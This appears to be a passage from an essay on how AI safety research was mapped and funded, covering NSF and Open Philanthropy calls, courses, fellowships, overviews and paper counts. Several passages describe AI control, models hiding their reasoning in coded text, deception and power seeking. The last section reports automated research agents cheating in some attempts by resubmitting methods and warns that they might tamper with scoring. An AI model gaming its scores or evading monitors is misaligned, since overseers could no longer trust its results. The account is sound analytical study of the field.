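The call's opening closely resembles the paper's abstract. Both describe systems that are growing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering "high-stakes settings", in that order. The call then contrasts safety with "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability", where the paper has "accuracy, speed, and scalability". Both texts also include the objection that developers test ML systems "pointwise", meaning one specific case at a time, which gives limited coverage. The other similarities could be coincidental, but "pointwise" is an unusual word, so whoever drafted the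 call almost certainly knew the paper.

Hendrycks may have been close to the drafting. When he announced the call on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, he wrote that it followed a year of negotiation. If he was right, the talks began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the sudden public interest in AI that followed the release cannot fully explain the program. NSF and Open Philanthropy had both funded his doctoral research. The NSF funding is weak evidence of a connection, since NSF supports thousands of graduate students, but Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship program was much smaller.

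The call does not follow the map exactly. NSF excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, which is half of robustness, perhaps because other programs already funded it. The call also leaves out systemic safety. But it invited researchers to reverse-engineer and interpret "the internal logic of learned models", which is interpretability. The 2021 paper had suggested tools for inspecting models but gave interpretability no section of its own.

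Applicants had to write sections called Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation, but they did not have to pick one of the paper's headings. NSF would return without review any proposal that lacked one of the four sections. Applicants had to state the conditions under which their system would be safe and give mathematical or experimental evidence that it was. Russell and colleagues had called this approach verification. Federal News Network also traced the program to engineering, calling it an attempt to apply lessons from building bridges and airplanes.

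One rule does match the thinking of the map's lead author. NSF excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks. Hendrycks devotes a lecture in his course to the same distinction and advises researchers to make progress on safety without speeding up AI in general. A team that proposed to make a car safer only by training it to recognize more objects would have had to change its proposal. This condition was much more specific than the Sloan Foundation's, which recipients could satisfy with a seminar. It is also the clearest case in AI safety of a written rule that came from the circle that drew a map and could have changed an application.

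### Eleven projects

In October 2023 NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects. At least six concern robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic scenarios. A Princeton project would monitor robots and step in when they were about to do something dangerous. Virginia Tech and UC Berkeley would study distributional shift in power systems, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison would work on detecting data unlike anything in a system's training set.

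All of this fits robustness and monitoring easily, but it would also fit the older engineering of safe control systems, which did not depend on any map from 2021. Only two summaries are clearly about AI that generates text or other content. One, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, includes aligning AI with "human values and societal norms", so alignment was included even though it was not a heading. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although the call had invited it. Perhaps few interpretability researchers applied, or reviewers preferred projects with guarantees.

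The Center for AI Safety is not among the recipients. UC Berkeley, where Hendrycks and Steinhardt worked in 2021, shares two awards, but the list includes universities but not investigators, so it does not show whether the map's authors benefited.

The money was new, and its conditions were narrower than those of an ordinary computer science grant, but it may mostly have reached people who already did this kind of work. Myers's estimate that even a small change of direction is expensive for medical researchers suggests that $1 million would more easily support an engineer's existing research than start a new line. The proposals would help to settle the question, especially any from a team that NSF rejected in 2023 and that changed its plan for the second deadline in January 2024.

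The headings also spread in print. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists "systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment" as the key approaches to one of its problems. The combination almost certainly comes from the 2021 paper, though repeating it took little effort.

### Two courses with little in common

Students who wanted an introduction to AI safety in 2023 could also take AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the syllabus, and volunteers in Cambridge, England, ran the first large groups in 2021. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact took over the course in 2022 and has since taught several thousand people.

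Hendrycks's team praised Ngo's course as the best conceptual overview and told students that their own did "not overlap much" with it. Ngo's students read about how an AI system might acquire goals of its own and how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Hendrycks's students programmed attacks on image classifiers and looked for backdoors. Both courses were presented as introductions to AI safety, but they taught largely different material, so neither map can have been the accepted description of the field at the time. A newcomer's idea of AI safety probably depended on which course they saw advertised first.

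The Cambridge syllabus also changed quickly. In 2021 interpretability shared a week with other approaches that did not fit elsewhere, but in the next version it had its own week. By 2024 BlueDot was also teaching AI control, an approach that researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research had set out only in late 2023. AI control aims to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted system check its work. A new area of AI safety could therefore enter the field's main introductory course within about a year, whereas anthropology never gained the place its researchers had hoped for in the cognitive science degrees.

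BlueDot could move this fast because it had no departments to bargain with and no accrediting body to satisfy. That freedom also makes its syllabus weak evidence of any one document's influence, because the teachers revised it to follow research that people were already doing. BlueDot later split the subject into several courses, teaching technical safety and governance separately, much as Dafoe's agenda and DeepMind's had separated them in 2018.

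### Fellows and their mentors

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, is a fellowship that grew out of a student initiative at Stanford in 2021. Fellows spend about ten weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and some continue for several more months. The program is divided into streams, each run by one or a few mentors from a company, university or nonprofit. The organizers group the streams under headings such as oversight, control, evaluations, interpretability and governance.

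An applicant could use the headings to find a stream, but the mentor sets the selection test, chooses the fellows and suggests the projects. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has taken on dozens of fellows. Some no doubt wanted to study interpretability whoever taught it, but others may have wanted to work with Nanda, whose tutorials many of them had already used, and would have followed him to another subject. If the organizers had merged interpretability with oversight under one heading, he would probably still have had many applicants.

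In a survey that MATS published in 2024, roughly four in five of the alumni who answered were working on AI safety, some at major AI companies and others on their own or at new nonprofits. This is a good result for a fellowship, but people who apply for ten weeks of AI safety research already want to do it, and alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer the survey. A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Even a large difference would only be evidence that the fellowship and its mentors had an effect, not that the categories on its website did.

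MATS therefore resembles the hexagon less than it resembles the Sloan grants at Amherst and San Diego, which also had their effect through the people who spent them.

### Twenty-one areas and some job titles

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That was twice the planned budget of the NSF program it had partnered on. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups: attacks on models and defenses against them, sophisticated misbehavior in language models, model transparency, theoretical grounds for trust, and other approaches.

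About a third of the areas fell under transparency. Reward hacking remained, but in a narrower form, in which a system deceives the people who judge its work. Safe exploration and the four headings of 2021 were gone. Many of the areas were specific enough for an applicant to start from, such as testing whether models hide their reasoning in coded text. A list like this probably influences what people propose more than a diagram could, since applicants have good reason to propose an experiment they know a funder wants.

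Open Philanthropy's list could therefore steer researchers strongly in the short term, but the direction came from the staff who wrote it and also assessed the proposals. They would presumably have favored the same work without publishing a list. Publishing it mainly helped people outside their circle, who would otherwise have had to guess what the staff wanted. A professor with no contacts in AI safety might not have applied without it.

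Job advertisements use yet another set of names. By 2025 Anthropic was recruiting for interpretability and "alignment science", and OpenAI for "preparedness", its term for work on catastrophic misuse and other severe risks. Google DeepMind had a team for AGI safety and alignment. The British government's AI Security Institute hired people to work on control, safeguard testing, and cyber and biological risks. These are only examples, but the same names recur in descriptions of the field. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of AI safety, repeats a description of the field's members as "alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control, and governance researchers".

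Alignment is the only word on that list that was also a heading in 2021. "Systemic safety" did appear in Britain, where the same institute offered £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety" in 2024. The institute used the phrase to mean protecting the wider society in which people use AI, a broader subject than cyberdefense and forecasting. The phrase may have come from Hendrycks and colleagues, but "systemic risk" is an old banking term, so the institute could easily have arrived at it independently. Few employers use it as a job title.

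Most of these employers are companies, nonprofits or government bodies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Their jobs therefore do not depend on a department voting for a new discipline, which Frickel and Gross and the National Academies considered a serious obstacle. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from 2026, finds that individual researchers with both academic and commercial credentials connect those two parts of the field. They can carry a research topic from one part to the other without anyone having to agree on a map.

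### The problem that was not on the list

Interpretability allows a comparison between named and omitted areas that was hard to make for cognitive science. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named safe exploration as one of their five topics and listed transparency among those they left out. Ten years later, interpretability has its own teams, fellowship streams and share of the grant money, while safe exploration continues mostly within older research on robotics and trial-and-error learning, including some NSF projects.

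Interpretability research is older than "Concrete Problems" (2016). In 2015, Chris Olah, one of that paper's two lead authors, helped to publish pictures of what Google's image-recognition networks respond to. He left interpretability off the paper's list of five problems but kept working on it, and later led research on it at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems correctly but says that interpretability, along with AI alignment and control, "emerged" from the 2016 agenda.

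Three causes of this growth don't depend on the categories of 2016. Olah's career explains more of the growth than any list does, because the people he trained and inspired went on to train others. The subject also suits beginners, who can examine a small network on one computer. As language models became more capable, their developers had more reason to learn how they worked.

The comparison is imperfect because interpretability had more room to grow than safe exploration, which was already well studied. The paper could also have helped interpretability indirectly by making safety a respectable subject for machine-learning researchers. Counting researchers by category would not detect this influence of the paper as a whole. But if the list had directed people toward its own five problems, safe exploration would not have faded while interpretability, which the list omitted, became one of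 the largest topics in the field.

### A study of the community

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published a study of how people enter AI safety, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal *First Monday*. They treated the field as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge, and analyzed four areas of its work: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

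They concluded that these activities reinforce one another. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. She never needs a map of the field. Her friends and reading lead her to the job, and by then she has absorbed the community's idea of which problems matter. Ahmed and her co-authors also argued that the community is sure to keep its influence on public debate about AI because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organizations.

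*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and highlights its findings on trust and reputation, close-knit networks and shared jargon, as well as the danger that everyone will come to think alike. This supports the rival explanation of founding maps, in which a network produces both the diagram and the jobs. It also fits the 2021 paper, whose authors, course and probably government call came from overlapping circles.

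The study is limited as evidence for that explanation. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to cover the neighboring community of AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, so they could not compare how the two communities recruit. They set out to describe a culture and did not measure how many people took the student's path or what those people would have done otherwise. They were also not neutral about the results. They wrote for a special issue on ideology and power in AI, and Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had watched the community with curiosity since graduate school at Berkeley.

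Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community through his FTX Future Fund. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching. According to Ahmed, they regarded it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. They had not joined a campus group and probably had not adopted anyone's list of problems, but the grant still gave them months to spend on research that the fund wanted. If they turned to safety only because of the money, it steered them more directly than the forums did.

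Ahmed had wondered whether the community would still exist a year later. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed, but AI safety kept growing, so its members evidently depended on more than one funder.

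## Newer overviews and counts of AI safety research, 2022–2026

By 2025 AI safety had enough research agendas that a new one could start by combining them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It drew on at least thirteen earlier frameworks from companies, government institutes and individual researchers, including Hendrycks. A second conference met in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in July, with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers.

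### Four ways to divide the same work

The recent overviews cover mostly the same topics but sort them differently. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts them by the cause of harm. Misuse is when a person uses a system to do damage. Misalignment is when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Mistakes are harms a system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise when many people, organizations and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

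DeepMind's plan deals only with misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, it proposes finding out early whether a model has dangerous capabilities, then restricting access and monitoring use. It addresses misalignment by training the model to behave well and adding monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails. Amodei and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in 2016, when they defined their subject as accidents and set deliberate abuse aside. Their example of a robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet would be a mistake in DeepMind's terms, because the robot doesn't know that this is dangerous, and the plan does not address mistakes.

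*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which 29 governments back, summarizes evidence and groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Singapore Consensus was meant to complement this report with research priorities, which it sorts by the stage at which the research would help: assessing a system's risks, developing the system, controlling it in use, and preparing society for failures. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual guide to the field, sorts mainly by method. Its headings include "evals" (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), white-box safety (looking inside a model) and "make AI solve it".

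Four overviews would classify a filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon in different ways. DeepMind would put it under misuse, and the International AI Safety Report under malicious use. The Singapore Consensus would put it under control, but would put research on how attackers get past it under development. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) puts such filters under black-box safety, which covers methods that don't require looking inside the model. A count of misuse research would therefore depend on which overview's categories were used.

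The 2026 Singapore Consensus excludes AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The 2021 paper had used a self-driving car as an example, and the two fatal crashes that Raji and Dobbe examined involved automated driving. But Casper and colleagues take up part of Raji and Dobbe's criticism in a section on how companies find and respond to problems, and they write that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. In their example, a company that discovers worrying behavior in its system might escalate the matter quickly or play it down to protect other priorities. Uber's managers rarely checked the recordings of their test drivers, a failure that would fit this section well if the Consensus covered self-driving cars.

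Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has a member in the secretariat. Both documents use the terms verification and control, and validity in the 2015 list is close to validation in the Singapore Consensus. The later terms may have come from the 2015 list, but Casper and colleagues say they follow "a classic safety engineering framework", so both documents could have taken them from engineers.

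### Seven topics from 2016 to 2026

The table below shows where, if at all, seven topics prominent in 2026 appear in two older lists and two recent overviews. A topic counts as a category if one of the document's main divisions is about it, and as a mention if it appears only as part of another topic or among subjects listed but set aside. Otherwise it counts as absent, even if the text contains a passing remark about it.

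| Topic | "Concrete Problems", 2016 | "Unsolved Problems", 2021 | DeepMind, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mention (set aside as "transparency") | Mention (monitoring) | Mention (an aid to other defenses) | Mention (development) |
| Deception by models | Absent | Mention (honesty) | Mention (misalignment) | Mention (development) |
| Misuse | Mention (set aside as "abuse") | Mention (cyberdefense) | Category | Mention (all four parts) |
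| Evaluations | Mention (experiments for each problem) | Mention (monitoring) | Mention (misuse) | Category (risk assessment) |
| Interacting agents | Mention (a remedy for side effects) | Absent | Mention (structural risks) | Mention (development and resilience) |
| Automated research | Absent | Absent | Mention (an assumption about the future) | Mention (control) |
| Effects on institutions | Mention (set aside as "policy") | Mention (forecasts for leaders) | Category (structural risks), but set aside | Category (societal resilience) |

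None of the seven topics was a main heading in 2016 or 2021. This comparison understates how well the early lists predicted later work, because the table starts from the topics of 2026. Reward hacking and scalable oversight, both on the 2016 list, are still active areas. Amodei and colleagues had also thought of most of the seven. They listed three among the subjects they were leaving out, and they mentioned in passing that a capable program might recognize a trip wire and avoid it, which is a form of deception. Only automated research is missing from both older lists.

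The coding is least certain for effects on institutions. The Singapore Consensus's part on societal resilience is mostly about how society can withstand AI failures, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Its part on risk assessment briefly covers what AI might do to governments and companies when nothing fails, in a passage on systems that gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence.

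Main headings are also a poor guide to how much work a topic gets. Interpretability is the largest topic in a recent count of safety papers, but neither DeepMind's plan nor the Singapore Consensus makes it a main division.

### Maps made from the literature

Some researchers have tried to map AI safety from its publications, much as Leydesdorff and Goldstone mapped cognitive science from its references. In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues used software to group writing on alignment by similarity, without preset categories, and found five clusters. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* describes four of them. Agent alignment concerned systems that learn to act in simulated or real environments. Foundational work developed theories of agency and decision-making. Tool alignment covered systems that only classify, predict or generate, including language models, and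 value alignment covered ways to learn what people want. The fifth cluster was governance.

Kirchner's team started from a collection of alignment writing, so the software could find divisions within alignment but could not show that a neighboring field belonged there too. With most clustering methods, researchers also choose the number of groups.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They followed guidelines from software engineering, including "snowballing", which means finding more papers through the references of those already collected. They found a great deal of work on practical problems in current systems, such as adversarial attacks and interpretability, and placed the field in an older tradition that includes the safety of aircraft and hospitals. They concluded that people can work on AI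 safety without believing in existential risk. Their choice of sources favored this conclusion, because many researchers who worry about existential risk publish on forums and company websites. But the review does show that researchers are doing this practical work and calling it safety.

*Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, counts the AI safety and AI ethics papers among 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences were general ones on machine learning and language processing, and three were about ethics and society. One language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and a related model then coded the likely candidates in detail. This left 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

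Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025. Safety papers increased fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580.

Three topics made up 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (422), and alignment training (398). AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together had 28 papers in six years. Silva and Oduro infer that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost missing from its peer-reviewed research.

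That is partly because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and companies often release their tests of dangerous capabilities in reports on particular models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025), which covers a single year and includes preprints, lists 34 papers on capability tests, 13 on tests of autonomy, 11 on tests of models' awareness of themselves and their situation, and 6 on tests for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. The two sources define their topics differently, so a ratio of their counts would be misleading. Still, research on dangerous capabilities is clearly more common than the conference count suggests, though both sources count few papers on weapons tests.

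Silva and Oduro checked their coding by running a model from another company on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement), so the exact totals should be treated with some caution. An author then reviewed the 131 cases where the labels differed and upheld the study's label in 96.

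These counts also depend on the maps they might be used to test. Silva and Oduro adapted their 19 safety topics from published agendas, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of co-authorship, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller compiled 114 safety keywords from surveys, some of which consider the five problems of 2016. If researchers worked on a safety problem that no agenda had named, these methods would either put their papers in the nearest existing category or miss them. So a count showing that the field's papers fall into the agendas' categories is weak evidence that the agendas steered research.

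### Two communities on one network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They narrowed these to 11,831 by keyword, then used a language model to remove papers that were not about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords. About 45 percent used only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms, and the rest used both. They also linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

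Their main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field, either safety or ethics. The most connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and these paths through the top authors disappeared once the 100 best-connected people were removed. They concluded that the link between the fields depends on a few individuals.

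The evidence for this last claim is weaker than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with copies in which they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the paths in those copies, and removing 100 people had the same effect as in the real network. Most co-author networks depend on a few prolific authors, whatever the subject.

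Other results point to a moderate separation. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to reach someone in safety than someone else in ethics. Within seven links, the gap between mixed pairs and same-field pairs was too small to rule out chance.

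The 83.1 percent figure is also hard to interpret. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as covering collaborations between people "exclusively focused" on one side, so they probably left out collaborations with the mixed authors, who are the most likely to connect the two fields. Some records may look mixed only because of the keywords, since "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term. The study is therefore good evidence that researchers who publish only on safety seldom work with those who publish only on ethics, but weaker evidence that the fields as a whole are cut off from each other.

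The two fields often publish in the same places. According to Silva and Oduro, 66 percent of ethics papers and 97 percent of safety papers appeared at the general conferences. The fields differ more in methods. Nearly 94 percent of safety papers measured results automatically, for instance by running a model on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people, compared with about 10 percent of ethics papers.

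### Did definitions create the divide?

Early definitions of AI safety may have reinforced the divide. The lists of 2016 and 2021 both left out fairness and privacy, and companies later drew a similar boundary in their safety policies. Most of these policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but Silva and Oduro found that most have no threshold for a model that treats racial groups unequally. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions, since their frameworks cover discrimination.

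Silva and Oduro's best evidence comes from several papers, which found that alignment training, or filters for toxic language and hate speech, harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers' abstracts describe the harm as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused it. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the harm in the language of safety. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

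Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their coding rules partly determined this result, because they classified social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They therefore recorded the vocabulary of each abstract separately from its label, and the figure of 3 in 254 comes from the vocabulary. But researchers choose words that reviewers will recognize, so the vocabulary could reflect a divide that already existed.

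The other explanation is that safety and ethics began as separate communities with separate funders. Roytburg and Miller trace safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that might end humanity, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the field's money. They trace ethics to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. Ethics researchers examined systems already in use and found, for example, that commercial face analysis made more errors on darker-skinned women. Groups with such different origins tend to see each other as competitors. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to guide the design of a model.

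Several of the six subjects that Amodei and colleagues left out in 2016 later became part of AI safety, which suggests that the definition did not mostly determine what counted as safety. Transparency became the field's largest topic under the name of interpretability. Abuse became one of the two concerns of DeepMind's plan, and security is in the plan's title. Policy became a specialty of its own, AI governance, which many safety organizations support. Fairness stayed in ethics. Privacy split, and Silva and Oduro count attacks that extract private data from language models as safety but methods for training on private data as ethics.

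Who worked on each problem explains this pattern better than the list does, as with Olah and interpretability. AI companies had to deal with misuse once the public could use their models. Fairness researchers already had their own field, and by 2018 their own conference, so they had less need of a place in AI safety, and few safety funders wanted to pay for their work. The definition may still have had a small effect. A company that consults the existing lists when writing a safety policy can easily leave out discrimination without anyone deciding to exclude it.

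Both studies start in 2020, so neither can show whether the two groups began working apart before or after the 2016 definitions. A count of their joint papers from about 2010 to 2019 would help. If the groups were already working apart before 2016, those definitions cannot have separated them.

Some people have since crossed the boundary. Deborah Raji, who criticized the 2016 list with Dobbe, helped write the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Kasirzadeh contributed to the 2026 report, as did Alondra Nelson, who had co-written a 2023 editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?" Counts of conference papers leave out joint reports like these, so the published figures may understate the contact between the two sides.

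### Categories that last a year or two

The Singapore Consensus had three parts in 2025 and four in 2026. Casper and colleagues made societal resilience a separate part because harm from misuse and malfunctions had kept growing despite efforts to prevent it. They also added a companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

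Kirchner's map became dated almost as quickly. In 2022 it made sense to group language models with the tools and apart from agents. By 2026 companies were selling language models that could control a user's browser or whole computer, and the boundary between two of his five clusters had largely disappeared. Researchers could have ended up in a different cluster without changing their interests.

The Shallow Review handles this by sorting the same work in several ways. Each entry gives a research agenda's general approach, some of the people involved and an estimate of its size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), for example, covers the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones and estimates that between 2 and 20 people work on it full time. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts the agendas again by a list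 of core problems another researcher published in 2023. Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six address the tendency of a goal-seeking system to resist correction. This resembles the space Bermúdez proposed for cognitive science, in which a study has a position on several axes, and it allows new categories to be added without discarding the old ones.

Working this quickly made the review less accurate. The compilers processed every alignment paper on the main preprint server and about 800 links, but spent only about two hours on each entry, and they call the result shallow. A reader from one of the listed organizations reported that three works in its entry had correct links but invented titles, probably generated by a language model. The review is useful for discovering lines of research, but its counts need checking.

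The fast turnover of headings probably limits how a map can influence the field. A funder can write a call for proposals in a few months, while a new heading is still current, but a university that needs a year or more to approve a degree may teach outdated headings.

### Ten failures for automated researchers

Until recently, a list of problems could affect research only if people read it and chose to follow it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave a list to AI agents instead. Kirchner, who had mapped the alignment literature in 2022, was by then at Anthropic. The list has ten items:

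- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into a harmful answer
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures that a deployed model might plausibly show. Only reward hacking was also a heading in 2016. Their list includes deception and power seeking, along with social bias and privacy, which the safety lists of 2016 and 2021 left out. The selection suggests that the divide between safety and ethics matters less when topics are chosen by whether a good benchmark exists.

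For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its score and the other agents' results before trying again.

The score on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

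(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that resists 60 percent of jailbreaks before training and 80 percent afterwards scores 0.5, because it gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.4. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. If a method scores 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

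The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement held on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favored the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

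In another experiment, they started each of 30 new runs from one of the human ideas. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. A human expert's advice on method therefore added little, at least for problems with established benchmarks. People had already contributed by choosing the ten failures and the tests for them.

The published literature also strongly influenced the agents' methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a well-known paper. For power seeking, 95 percent used a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run on sycophancy, the improvement fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though one run is too few to be sure. The researchers could get more original methods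 by rejecting familiar ones. The more original method did much better on power seeking in a separate audit of the model's behavior, but worse on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. None of the methods they reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

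This kind of list leaves less room for interpretation than a research agenda written for people. A student who read about side effects in 2016 could decide what the term meant, invent an experiment or conclude that the problem was badly posed. The agents received a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, and they could change the method but not the goal.

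Problems without a benchmark get no attention in such a system. Chen and colleagues name this as a weakness, since some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. The same would apply to effects on institutions, because nobody can measure in 30 minutes whether a government depends too heavily on AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard for people to judge, because the agents' errors may go unnoticed. Automation is therefore likely to speed up work on the problems that are already easiest to measure.

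The cost difference could make this effect large. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while they pay human researchers $150 an hour. If laboratories adopt such agents widely, whoever chooses the benchmarks will decide where thousands of hours of work go. To keep the list from falling behind, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of past AI systems to predict new failures in the next ones, so that people could build the tests in advance.
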